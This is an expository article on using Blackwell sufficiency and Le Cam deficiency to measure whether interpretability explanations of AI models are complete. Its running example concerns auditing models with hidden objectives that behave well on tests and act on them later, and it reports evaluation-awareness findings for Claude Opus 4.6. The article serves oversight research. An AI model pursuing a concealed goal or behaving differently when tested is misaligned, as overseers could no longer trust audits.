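# Blackwell sufficiency and Le Cam deficiency as measures of whether an explanation of an AI model is complete

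## What would it mean for an explanation of a model to be complete?

Blackwell sufficiency and Le Cam deficiency come from the comparison of experiments, a branch of statistics that David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam developed between the early 1950s and the mid-1960s. Both concern whether one source of information can replace another. If signal A is Blackwell sufficient for signal B, a person who sees only A can do at least as well in every decision as a person who sees only B. If A is not sufficient, Le Cam deficiency bounds how much worse the person who sees only A can do.

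Interpretability researchers face a similar problem. They write explanations of models that are too large for anyone to read directly, and other people rely on those explanations instead of the models' internals. In Blackwell's sense, an explanation is complete if someone who has it can make any decision as well as they could with access to the internals. Researchers also use "complete" in other senses, and an explanation can be complete in those senses but still lead its reader to the wrong decision.

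### Activations and explanations

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. The activations and the parameters fixed by training make up the model's internals. Developers can record all of these numbers, but interpreting them is difficult because single numbers seldom match single ideas. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

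An explanation of a model's internals gives an overseer something more readable in their place. One form of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and the connections between them that produces some behaviour. Researchers can test a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with neutral reference values and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

Another form of explanation uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions in the space of activations. It approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where nearly all the weights are zero. Researchers call the directions features and label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

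*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The describing model gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The reward doesn't require the description to be true, and the descriptions do contain false details. For example, a description of an activation from a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king the passage never mentions.

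A complete explanation of a network is always available. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that a list of all the network's operations and parameters is perfectly complete. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about the full trace of a computation on one input, which amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. Both works add that such explanations are hard to understand or not very illuminating. Any explanation a person can use will therefore leave something out, and whether that matters depends on what the person has to decide.

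### An overseer who must approve or hold a model

Suppose a developer has trained a model and an overseer must decide whether to approve its release. The model is either benign or has a hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues but does not disclose and that ordinary tests may miss. The overseer sees an explanation of the model but not its internals. This case is simplified but close to practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions in a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and also gave the descriptions to automated auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

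van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, sets out the standard vocabulary for such decisions. The state, S, is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends, here whether the model is benign or has a hidden objective. The loss L(s, a) is the cost of taking action a when the state is s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior π(s) is the probability that the overseer gives to each state before seeing anything. A signal is whatever the overseer then observes, and an experiment is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability P(x | s) of each possible observation x. H stands for the signal that the internals would provide, and Z for the explanation.

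A decision rule d picks an action for each observation. The Bayes risk of a signal X is the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach with it:

R(X) = min over d of Σₛ π(s) Σₓ P(x | s) L(s, d(x))

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and the other 900 are benign. Approving a model with a hidden objective incurs a loss of 1, holding back a benign model incurs a loss of 0.2, and either correct decision incurs no loss. A thorough reading of the internals raises an alarm for 90% of the models with a hidden objective and 10% of the benign ones. The explanation includes a random half of these alarms and no others.

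| What the overseer sees | Models flagged | Best rule | Loss per 1,000 models | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | approve all | 100 | 0.100 |
| The explanation, Z | 45 hidden, 45 benign | hold the flagged models | 45 × 0.2 + 55 = 64 | 0.064 |
| The internals, H | 90 hidden, 90 benign | hold the flagged models | 90 × 0.2 + 10 = 28 | 0.028 |

The explanation reduces the overseer's expected loss by more than a third, but that loss is still 0.036 higher than it would be if the overseer could read the internals.

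The gap can disappear under a different loss. Suppose the loss for holding a benign model is 1, the same as for approving a bad one. A flagged model is as likely to be benign as not, so an alarm from any source no longer gives the overseer a reason to prefer holding. All three Bayes risks are then 0.1, and the explanation loses nothing. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the general point that the information a network's learned representation must keep depends on the loss. Serving well in one decision is therefore fairly weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

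### Four meanings of "complete"

Barez and colleagues define completeness as how much of a model's behaviour the identified parts explain. They list different kinds of measures. One compares rebuilt activations with the originals, while another counts the inputs on which the identified parts make a real difference to the output.

An explanation of a model can be called complete in at least four senses. It may reproduce the model's activations, predict its outputs, name every cause of those outputs, or support every decision that the internals would support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to answer a chosen range of questions about the network, with a chosen measure of error. On this view, an explanation can be complete in one sense but not another, because a surrogate that answers one range of questions perfectly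 may do badly on a different range.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score their descriptions by how well they reproduce the activations, using the fraction of variance explained (FVE). This is one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. For example, suppose an activation has 100 numbers that vary independently and by the same amount. Ninety-nine follow the topic and style of the prompt, and the last differs between benign models and models with a hidden objective. An explanation that gives the ninety-nine exactly, but only the average for the last, has an FVE of 0.99. It is useless to the overseer, because each possible explanation is equally likely whether the model is benign or has a hidden objective, so the Bayes risk stays at 0.1.

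If H consists of these activations, a reader who can rebuild them exactly from an explanation can do anything that a reader of the internals can do. But the text descriptions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, and a score below 1 does not show which part of the activations is missing.

An explanation could be called complete if it predicts the model's outputs. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used "completeness" in roughly this sense, for how far a set of concepts suffices to explain a model's behaviour. In the running case, suppose a model with a hidden objective behaves perfectly on every test prompt and acts on the objective only after the tests are over. The explanation "answers helpfully and declines dangerous requests" predicts its behaviour on the test prompts as well as any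 explanation could, but it predicts a benign model's behaviour equally well. It cannot help the overseer decide, because the overseer would read the same explanation whether or not the model had a hidden objective.

The internals might still differ on those same prompts, for example if the model represents the fact that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internals indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being evaluated when its outputs did not mention it. This is not evidence of a hidden objective, and they acknowledge that they cannot check the descriptions against the model's actual beliefs. They did find that such descriptions were more common on test transcripts than in real use, and less common after they made the tests more realistic. It is therefore at least plausible that activations carry decision-relevant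 information that the outputs do not.

An explanation can predict every output and still omit some of the causes. Large networks often contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behaviour, a condition that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. When researchers disable one pathway, another may compensate and leave the behaviour unchanged. A circuit that includes only one of two such pathways can therefore reproduce every output. An overseer who used this circuit to remove a hidden objective would disable the pathway it includes, then approve a model in which the other pathway still works.

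A full list of causes would fix that fault, but it would not settle whether to approve or hold. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can encode information that later computation never uses. A dormant objective could be present in the activations on the test prompts without affecting any output, and a correct list of what caused those outputs would then omit it.

Even if the list covered all possible inputs, and not only the tested ones, it would not serve every decision. An overseer deciding whether to allow further training might need to know about information in the model that no output depends on yet. Covering all inputs still seems a reasonable goal, because the list would then include every objective that would ever affect the model's output, but nobody can run a large model on every input.

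One standard for completeness is that the explanation supports every decision, as measured by the overseer's loss. Relative to a given state S, the explanation is complete if R(Z) is no higher than R(H) for every prior and every loss. There are infinitely many such cases to check, but Blackwell's theorem replaces them with a single condition on Z and H.

Under this standard, a one-line text can be complete if it states the prior and the probability, given the model's internals, that the model has a hidden objective. The text doesn't reproduce any activations, predict any outputs or identify any causes, and many people would hesitate to call it an explanation. But it supports every decision that depends only on whether there is a hidden objective, and an overseer with a different prior can correct for the difference. Completeness in this sense is always relative to a particular unknown. The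 same text becomes incomplete if the overseer needs to know what the objective is, because the state then has more than two values.

The full list of a model's operations and parameters is complete for any unknown fact about what the model computes, even though no human could work through it. It counts as complete because the Bayes risk is the expected loss of a reader who makes the best possible use of the explanation, and real overseers may do much worse.

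### How far the literature has gone

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, come closest to this last standard. They treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it can improve performance on a decision task. They specify the task by a state, a set of actions, a prior and a utility (a payoff to maximise, where van Rooyen uses a loss to minimise). They distinguish what an ideal reasoner could gain from what people actually gain. In one demonstration, which resembles the running case, an overseer must judge from sparse autoencoder features whether a model's training data included toxic comments.

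Guo and colleagues also use Blackwell's theorem, to prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both. The proof assumes the model is fixed. If the reasoner doesn't know what kind of model it is, an explanation drawn from the model's activations can add information, because two models can give the same answer to the same prompt and differ internally. Guo and colleagues benchmark decisions against the information in the input rather than in the model's internals. When the payoff is uncertain, they take the worst case over a family of scoring rules, but they do not use Le Cam deficiency.

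Other recent work applies the comparison of experiments to related problems. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) defines a deficiency for one loss at a time, as the extra risk of acting on a learned representation of the input instead of the input itself. *Le Cam Distortion* (2025) uses deficiency to study transfer learning, in which a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) starts from Blackwell's ordering and compares predictors whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also draws on the comparison of experiments, to study what can be learned from the probabilities of a language model's possible answers.

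None of these compares an explanation of a network with the network's internals. A search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no work that scores explanations of neural networks by Le Cam deficiency. The search did not cover forums or news, so someone may have proposed the idea informally.

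## When can one signal replace another for every decision?

Blackwell's theorem requires only that someone who has Z alone can imitate H without knowing the state, using random numbers if necessary. Whether this is possible depends on two tables of probabilities, and if the tables are small, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check.

### Experiments and garblings as matrices

When there are finitely many states and outcomes, an experiment is a matrix with one row for each state and one column for each outcome. Each row lists the probabilities of the outcomes in that state, so it sums to 1. In the running case, the internals raise a flag with probability 0.9 if the model has a hidden objective and 0.1 if it is benign. A kernel is also a matrix whose rows sum to 1, but it has one row for each outcome of one signal and one column for each outcome of another.

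Suppose the explanation passes on the flag from the internals but flips it a quarter of the time. Multiplying the matrix for H by the matrix for this kernel gives the matrix for Z:

```
      H                kernel               Z
[ 0.9   0.1 ]     [ 0.75   0.25 ]     [ 0.7   0.3 ]
[ 0.1   0.9 ]  ×  [ 0.25   0.75 ]  =  [ 0.3   0.7 ]
```

The top row of H and Z is for a model with a hidden objective, and the left column is for a flag. The 0.7 is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, where the first term covers true flags that are kept and the second covers missing flags that a flip adds. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines one signal as a garbling of another if some kernel matrix turns the second into the first, so Z is a garbling of H. The earlier explanation that included a random half of the alarms was also a garbling, with a kernel that keeps each flag with probability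 0.5 and never adds one.

If the two states are equally likely and both kinds of error have a loss of 1, the best rule with either signal is to hold the flagged models and approve the rest. An overseer who follows this rule errs with probability 0.1 using H and 0.3 using Z.

Could someone who has only Z undo the flips? Suppose they raise a new flag with probability x after a flag in Z and with probability y after no flag. To imitate H they need

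0.7x + 0.3y = 0.9 and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.1.

Adding the equations gives x + y = 1, and subtracting them gives x − y = 2. The only solution is x = 1.5 and y = −0.5, which are not probabilities, so the inverse of the matrix that turns H into Z is not a kernel. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes code that does this kind of check by searching for the kernel with the smallest mismatch. For the lecture's pair of signals, the mismatch falls to about five billionths in one direction and stays at 0.14 in the other.

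### Blackwell's theorem

The theorem states that H is a garbling of Z if and only if R(Z) ≤ R(H) for every finite set of actions, every loss and every prior.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, built on an idea of Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, who compared experiments by the expected losses that a decision-maker could attain with each. He proved that if a kernel turns one signal into another, the first is at least as good for every decision. He proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers infinitely many.

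The easy direction has a short proof, which van Rooyen gives in the language of composed kernels. Suppose a kernel K turns Z into H, so that in every state s

P(h | s) = sum over z of P(z | s) K(h | z).

Fix any prior and loss, and let d be the best rule for a person who sees H. A person who sees only Z can draw an imitation h with the probabilities K(h | z) and then take the action d(h). In state s, their expected loss is

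sum over z and h of P(z | s) K(h | z) L(s, d(h)) = sum over h of P(h | s) L(s, d(h)).

The right-hand side is the expected loss of the person who sees H, and averaging it over the prior gives R(H). This procedure is random, while R(Z) is a minimum over rules that pick a single action for each observation. But for each z, the procedure's expected loss is an average over the actions it might pick, and at least one of those actions does no worse than the average. Hence R(Z) ≤ R(H).

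### The hard direction

The converse, that a kernel exists whenever Z does at least as well in every decision, is less obvious. The usual proof assumes that no kernel exists and constructs a decision in which Z does worse.

The 0.7/0.3 example shows the idea in two dimensions. Each signal that gives a yes-or-no flag is a point whose coordinates are the probability of a flag given a hidden objective and the probability of a flag given a benign model. H is the point (0.9, 0.1). The signals that a kernel can produce from Z fill a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.7, 0.3), (1, 1) and (0.3, 0.7). The first coordinate exceeds the second by at most 0.4 in the parallelogram but by 0.8 at H, so H lies outside. The line where the difference is 0.6 separates H from the parallelogram.

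That line corresponds to a decision in which an overseer holds flagged models, with equal priors and equal losses for the two kinds of error. The overseer errs with probability (1 − excess)/2, which is 0.1 for H and at least 0.3 for any signal made from Z. A line that separates H from the parallelogram therefore gives a loss under which H is better.

Liang proves the general case as follows, following an argument by de Oliveira. Let C be the set of all matrices obtained by applying a kernel to Z. A mixture of two kernels is also a kernel, so C is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is also closed and bounded. If no kernel turns Z into H, then H lies outside C. By the separating hyperplane theorem, we can then give each matrix entry a weight v(s, h) so that the weighted sum of H's entries is strictly lower than that of every matrix in C. Adding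 a constant to all the weights, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change the comparison, so we can choose weights between 0 and 1.

Now consider a decision in which a person must name one of the outcomes of H, and naming h in state s incurs a loss of v(s, h). Give all states equal prior probability. A person who sees H can name the outcome they see, and their expected loss is then H's weighted sum divided by the number of states. A person who sees Z must use some rule for naming outcomes. That rule is a kernel, so its result lies in C and its expected loss is strictly higher. R(Z) therefore exceeds R(H) in this decision. It follows that if R(Z) does not exceed R(H) in any decision, some kernel must turn Z into H.

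The proof does not establish that the decision is realistic, so an explanation can fail Blackwell's test because of a loss that no overseer would face.

The theorem is somewhat surprising because it supplies a single kernel that works for every loss, even though R(Z) ≤ R(H) allows the person with Z to use a different method for each one. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, derives this from a game, based on a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick. One player chooses the losses and the other chooses the kernel, and the second player's equilibrium choice works for every loss.

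The prior π enters the Bayes risk only through the product π(s)L(s, a), so changing the prior has the same effect as rescaling the loss in each state. Checking every loss at one prior that gives every state positive probability is therefore enough. Two overseers who disagree about how common hidden objectives are will still agree about whether Z is sufficient for H.

### Why the kernel must not know the state

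Blackwell's definition requires the same kernel in every state. Without that requirement, a blank page would be sufficient for any signal. Its reader could reproduce the distribution of H exactly by raising a flag with probability 0.9 if the model has a hidden objective and 0.1 if it is benign. This rule is useless because following it requires already knowing whether the model has a hidden objective, which is what the overseer wants to find out. Forré (2021), in *Transitional Conditional Independence*, treats this requirement as the whole point of Blackwell's comparison.

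A researcher can break the rule less visibly by fitting one reconstructor to models known to have a hidden objective and another to models known to be benign. In the 0.7/0.3 example, a kernel that always flags after a flag in Z, and flags two thirds of the time otherwise, reproduces H perfectly for models with a hidden objective (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9). A kernel that flags a third of the time after a flag in Z, and never otherwise, reproduces H perfectly for benign models (0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1). Both reconstructors could get a perfect score, but an overseer faced with a new model wouldn't know which to use.

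Something similar could happen with the text descriptions in Fraser-Taliente et al. If the reconstructor is a copy of the model under audit, it too may differ depending on whether that model has a hidden objective. Accurate reconstruction would then not show that a single kernel works in both states.

### Signals that cannot replace each other

Often neither of two signals is more informative than the other. Suppose signal A flags half of the models with a hidden objective and no benign ones, while signal B flags all the models with a hidden objective and half of the benign ones. The last two columns of the table give the posterior, which is the probability of a hidden objective after seeing the signal, for a model that was equally likely beforehand to have a hidden objective or be benign.

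| Signal | Flags, hidden objective | Flags, benign | Posterior after a flag | Posterior after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |

No kernel can turn A into B. Such a kernel would raise a new flag with probability x when A flags a model and probability y when A doesn't. A flags half of the models with a hidden objective and B flags all of them, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, which forces x = y = 1. The kernel would then flag every benign model too, but B flags only half of them.

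Suppose a kernel turns B into A by outputting a flag with probability x when B flags a model and probability y when B does not. B flags every model with a hidden objective and A flags half of them, so x = 0.5. B flags half of benign models and A flags none, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0, which forces x = 0. These requirements contradict each other, so no kernel turns B into A either.

A flag from A proves that a model has a hidden objective, and the absence of a flag from B proves that a model is benign. Neither signal can prove what the other can. With equal priors, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, either signal leads to an error rate of 0.25. Which one an overseer should prefer depends on whether it is worse to miss a hidden objective or to treat a benign model as having one.

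For two states and signals with two outcomes, Blackwell showed that one signal is sufficient for another exactly when the range between its two posteriors contains the other's range. A kernel averages posteriors, so it can pull them together but not push them apart. The 0.9/0.1 signal has a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which contains the range from 0.3 to 0.7. A's range runs from 1/3 to 1 and B's from 0 to 2/3, so neither contains the other. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version for more states. This version applies when the first signal has as many outcomes as there are states and its posteriors form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle if there are three states. A kernel to the second signal then exists exactly when all the second signal's posteriors lie inside that simplex.

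With three states, even a very strong signal may fail to replace a very weak one. Suppose a model may be benign, have a minor hidden objective or have a serious one. Signal C flags these with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. Signal D flags them with probabilities 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6, so it is barely informative. Applying any kernel to C leaves the probability of a flag for a minor objective halfway between the other two. In D that probability is 0.5 and the halfway point is 0.525, so no kernel turns C into D.

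With equal priors, the probability of a minor objective is one third after C, whether or not there is a flag. After D, it is about 0.32 with a flag and 0.34 without. C separates benign models from seriously bad ones very well, but an overseer who only needs to know whether the objective is minor learns nothing from it. D belongs to a family of examples that Blackwell used to show how much harder the relation is to satisfy with more than two states. An arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can break the relation.

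Common summaries of information do not detect this problem. Liu constructed two signals about three states with the same mismatch as C and D. The first has a higher Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well data distinguish two states, than the second for every pair of states in either order. Yet the first is not sufficient for the second, however many times both are observed. This refuted a conjecture by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz that a set of such comparisons would be enough in large samples. An explanation that scores highly at distinguishing each pair of states may therefore still be incomplete.

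### What an explanation can afford to discard

Many explanations of a model are computed from its internals alone, perhaps with added randomness unrelated to the state. Any such explanation Z is a garbling of H. By the easy direction of the theorem, R(H) ≤ R(Z) in every decision, so better writing or choice of features cannot make Z more informative than H. Z can match H in every decision only if there is also a kernel from Z to H.

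Suppose the explanation gives the same text for two different readings of the internals. If those readings would lead an overseer to assign different probabilities to a hidden objective, some loss function puts the threshold for approval between those probabilities. Under that loss, the overseer should hold the model after one reading and approve it after the other, but can't do so from the text alone. If the probabilities are the same, merging the readings does no harm. The explanation may therefore discard every detail of H except those that affect how strongly H favours one state over another.

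This is the classical idea of a sufficient statistic, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1920s. A summary T of the data is sufficient if, once T is known, the rest of the data has the same distribution in every state. That distribution is the kernel that leads back. The Fisher–Neyman theorem, which Forré restates in terms of kernels, gives a way to recognise such a summary from a formula. T is sufficient when the probability of the data factors as

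P(h | s) = g(s, T(h)) × m(h),

so that the state affects the probability only through T.

For example, suppose an auditor reads a model's internals on three prompts to judge its state, which is either "hidden objective" or "benign". Given the state, each prompt independently raises a flag, with probability 0.9 if the model has a hidden objective and 0.1 if it is benign. If k prompts raise a flag, a particular sequence of flags has probability 0.9^k × 0.1^(3−k) in the first state and 0.1^k × 0.9^(3−k) in the second. Both depend only on k, so the count is sufficient. Someone told only "two of the three" can pick one of the three possible orders at random, and the result is as useful as the full reading for any decision about the state. The text "at least one prompt raised a flag" is not sufficient because it merges cases that can call for different decisions. With equal priors, the probability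 of a hidden objective is 0.1 after one flag and more than 0.998 after three.

A sufficient explanation can be very short. In the earlier example of an activation with 100 numbers, only the last number depended on whether the model had a hidden objective. An explanation that gave this number exactly and the averages of the other 99 would have an FVE of 0.01, yet it would be complete for that question. Blackwell also proved that the posterior under equal priors is always as useful as the whole experiment. This is why the earlier one-line text, which gave only a prior and a probability, could be complete.

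van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, studied the opposite case, features that have to serve every possible unknown about the data, and proved that good features of this kind exist only if a decoder can rebuild the data from them with a low probability of error. The reason is that the unknown might be the data itself. An explanation written for no particular question would have to encode the whole activation, so it could save very little.

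A signal can replace the internals without making them redundant. Liang points out that garbling concerns each signal's distribution in each state and does not determine how the two signals vary together. Suppose Z comes from an examination of the training data instead of the internals, has the same 0.9/0.1 accuracy as H, and makes its errors independently of H's. Z and H are then sufficient for each other, but having both is better than having only one. With the original costs and 100 bad models in 1,000, the overseer's loss is 28 with either signal alone. With both, the best rule is to hold only the models that both flag, which lowers the loss to 20.8.

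When an explanation Z is computed from the model's internals H alone, adding Z to H tells the overseer nothing new. So if Z matches H for every decision, an overseer who has Z gains nothing by also seeing H. If Z also draws on outside evidence, such as training records, H is redundant only if Z is sufficient for Z and H together, which is a stricter condition than matching H.

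## How is a shortfall in information measured?

Blackwell's test is pass or fail, and an explanation that fails may be nearly as useful as the internals or almost worthless. In 1964 Le Cam replaced the test with a number, the deficiency, which measures how closely a kernel can imitate H from Z. The deficiency is also the most an overseer can lose, in any decision, by having Z instead of H.

### Imitating one signal from another

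Deficiency measures the closeness of two distributions over the same outcomes by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. Total variation lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no flag, it is the absolute difference between the two flag probabilities.

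Let H(s) be the distribution of H in state s, and KZ(s) the distribution of the imitation that a kernel K makes from Z in that state. The deficiency of Z relative to H is

δ(Z→H) = min over K of max over s of TV(KZ(s), H(s)).

The same kernel must work for every state, and its score is its largest error in any state. The deficiency is zero exactly when H is a garbling of Z.

Take the explanation that flags 70% of models with a hidden objective and 30% of benign ones, and internals that flag 90% and 10%. Suppose the kernel raises a new flag with probability x after a flag in Z and with probability y otherwise. Its imitation flags too few of the bad models and too many of the benign ones, by

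0.9 − (0.7x + 0.3y) and (0.3x + 0.7y) − 0.1.

These two errors add up to 0.8 − 0.4(x − y), which is at least 0.4 because x − y cannot exceed 1. The larger error is therefore at least 0.2. Copying the flag unchanged (x = 1, y = 0) makes both errors exactly 0.2, so δ(Z→H) = 0.2.

A blank page, which gives an overseer no information, provides a baseline for judging whether 0.2 is large. The best imitation from a blank page flags half of all models at random, which is wrong by 0.4 in both states, so the explanation halves the deficiency. With two states, no deficiency can exceed 0.5, because even if H reveals the state, a reader with no information can guess it by tossing a coin and be right half the time.

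Delatte (2022) points out in *Le Cam's comparison of experiments* that some authors leave out the factor of one half in total variation. This doubles the deficiency for the same pair of signals, so published values need care when compared.

### Why the direction matters

δ(Z→H) and δ(H→Z) are different questions. If the explanation comes from the internals alone, a kernel already leads from H to Z, so δ(H→Z) = 0 however poor the explanation is. Only δ(Z→H) says what the reader of the explanation is missing.

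Le Cam also defined a symmetric distance, Δ(Z, H), which is the larger of the two deficiencies. *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory* (2011) describes two experiments as close if a randomisation of each approximates the other well. Signals that look different can be at distance zero, as a long reading and a short sufficient summary of it are. For an explanation drawn only from the internals, the Le Cam distance is δ(Z→H).

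Neither signal A nor signal B can replace the other, and they are equally deficient. A flags half of the models with a hidden objective and no benign ones. B flags all the models with a hidden objective and half of the benign ones. The best way to imitate B from A is to keep every flag and add new ones with some probability y when A is silent. Compared with B, the imitation flags a share of the models with a hidden objective that is too low by 0.5 − 0.5y, and a share of the benign ones that is too high by y − 0.5. The errors are equal at y = 2/3, where both are 1/6.

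To imitate A from B, the reader keeps each flag with probability x and never adds one. The errors are 0.5 − x for models with a hidden objective and 0.5x for benign ones. They are equal at x = 1/3, where both are again 1/6. No other kernel has a smaller worst-case error in either direction.

Signal C flagged benign models, models with a minor objective and models with a serious one with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. Signal D, which is barely informative, flagged them with probabilities 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. An imitation of D made from C can match D on the benign and serious models, but it then flags models with a minor objective with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5. Lowering all three of the imitation's probabilities by 0.0125 brings each within 0.0125 of D's, so δ(C→D) = 0.0125. In the other direction, δ(D→C) is 3/7, or about 0.43. Blackwell's test correctly classifies the two signals as incomparable,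 but it doesn't show that C can almost fully replace D.

### The randomisation theorem

Le Cam's randomisation theorem connects imitation to decisions. It states that δ(Z→H) ≤ ε if and only if

R(Z) ≤ R(H) + ε

for every finite set of actions, every loss between 0 and 1 and every prior. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, proves an equivalent form, in which the deficiency equals the largest amount by which the value of H can exceed the value of Z.

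The direction from imitation to decisions extends the argument for Blackwell's theorem. A person who sees only Z again draws an imitation h, now from the best available kernel, and takes the action d(h) that the best rule for H prescribes. If Q(h | s) is the probability of drawing h in state s, this person's expected loss in that state exceeds that of the person with H by

Σₕ [Q(h | s) − P(h | s)] L(s, d(h)).

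Only outcomes that the imitation produces too often can increase this sum, and each adds at most its excess probability, because no loss is greater than 1. The total excess probability is the total variation between Q and P, which is at most ε. The bound still holds after averaging over the prior, and the best rule for Z does at least as well.

Wang proves the converse with a minimax argument, which can be described as a game when the signals are finite. A reader picks a kernel, and an opponent picks a state s and a set B of outcomes. The opponent's score is the probability of B under H minus its probability under the imitation, both in state s. Total variation is the largest such difference, so the opponent can score at most δ(Z→H) against the reader's best kernel. By the minimax theorem, the opponent can draw s and B from a probability distribution that gives an average score of at least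 δ(Z→H) against every kernel.

The opponent's strategy defines a decision problem. The prior for s is the probability that the opponent picks s. A person must name an outcome of H, and the loss from naming h in state s is the probability that the opponent's set for that state leaves h out. Someone with H can name the outcome they see, while someone with Z has to use some kernel to choose an outcome, and their expected loss is at least δ(Z→H) higher. The bound is therefore tight, because the overseer loses that much in this decision.

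These decisions are easy to find for A and B. Suppose both errors carry a loss of 1, and two thirds of the models have a hidden objective. An overseer with B errs on one model in six, and an overseer with A errs on one in three, so having A instead of B raises the average loss by 1/6. If only one third of the models have a hidden objective, the overseer with A errs on one in six and the overseer with B errs on one in three.

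### What the guarantee covers

Deficiency can be converted into the units of the loss. Suppose the worst result of a release decision costs $50 million more than the best, and the explanation has a deficiency of 0.02. Then an overseer who makes the best use of the explanation has an expected cost at most $1 million (0.02 × $50 million) higher than with the model's internals. The same bound holds for any decision with that range of costs. The range has to be limited because multiplying all the stakes by ten also multiplies the shortfall by ten.

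Mariucci (2016) explains in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* that the bound also holds state by state. For every rule that uses H, some rule that uses Z has an expected loss at most ε higher in each state. An overseer who cannot name a prior therefore still has a guarantee. With a deficiency of 0.02, the share of hidden objectives missed and the share of benign models held back each rise by at most 0.02. Delatte adds that the converted rule need not depend on the loss, so the reader can fix one kernel and then apply whatever rule suits the decision, as if they had seen the internals.

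The guarantee does not hold for a reader who misunderstands the explanation or does not know the kernel. It can also be far too pessimistic for a particular decision. In the original running case, the explanation that passes on half of the alarms has a deficiency of 4/15, or about 0.27, but it raises the overseer's expected loss by only 0.036. The worst decision problem for this explanation is one where the two errors are equally bad and 63% of models have a hidden objective, compared with 10% in the running case.

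Sometimes an overseer has several explanations and can choose which to read once the decision is known. Wang shows that the worst shortfall is then the smallest deficiency achievable by picking one at random, with whatever probabilities work best, and telling the reader which was picked. Suppose a third signal, G, flags 75% of models with a hidden objective and 25% of benign ones. A and B each have a deficiency of 1/12 relative to G. But using a coin toss to choose between A and B produces flags at exactly G's rates, so an overseer who can choose between them does at least as well in every decision as one with G.

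### Averaging over a known prior

If the overseer knows how common each state is, weighted deficiency may be the better measure. It replaces the worst state with an average:

δ_π(Z→H) = min over K of Σₛ π(s) TV(KZ(s), H(s)).

van Rooyen proves the matching randomisation theorem, in which the prior stays fixed and only the actions and the loss vary. In the running case, with a hidden objective in 10% of models, the weighted deficiency is about 0.042. That is close to the actual shortfall of 0.036, so most of the gap between 0.036 and 0.27 came from priors that this overseer does not hold.

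van Rooyen and Williamson note that the ordinary deficiency is the largest weighted deficiency over all priors. They also note that if the prior gives every state some probability, the weighted version is zero only when the ordinary one is.

A weighted deficiency can be small merely because one state is rare. If one model in 1,000 has a hidden objective, a blank page has a weighted deficiency of only 0.0008 relative to the 0.9/0.1 internals. The page looks nearly complete because even approving every model unread has an expected loss of at most 0.001. The ordinary deficiency of the same blank page is 0.4.

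### Deficiency as a linear program

When the states and outcomes are finite in number, a computer can find the deficiency by linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the kernel entries K(h | z), a bound M(s, h) on each error and a bound t on the total variation:

```
minimise t, subject to

K(h | z) ≥ 0   and   Σₕ K(h | z) = 1                       for every z
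−M(s, h) ≤ P(h | s) − Σ_z P(z | s) K(h | z) ≤ M(s, h)      for every s and h
½ Σₕ M(s, h) ≤ t                                           for every s
```

The constraints on K make it a kernel. Those on M make each M(s, h) at least as large as the absolute error, and the last line makes t at least the total variation in the worst state. Van Rooyen gives the program for the weighted version, which minimises the prior-weighted sum of the errors. His objective leaves out the factor of a half, so its value must be halved to match the definition here.

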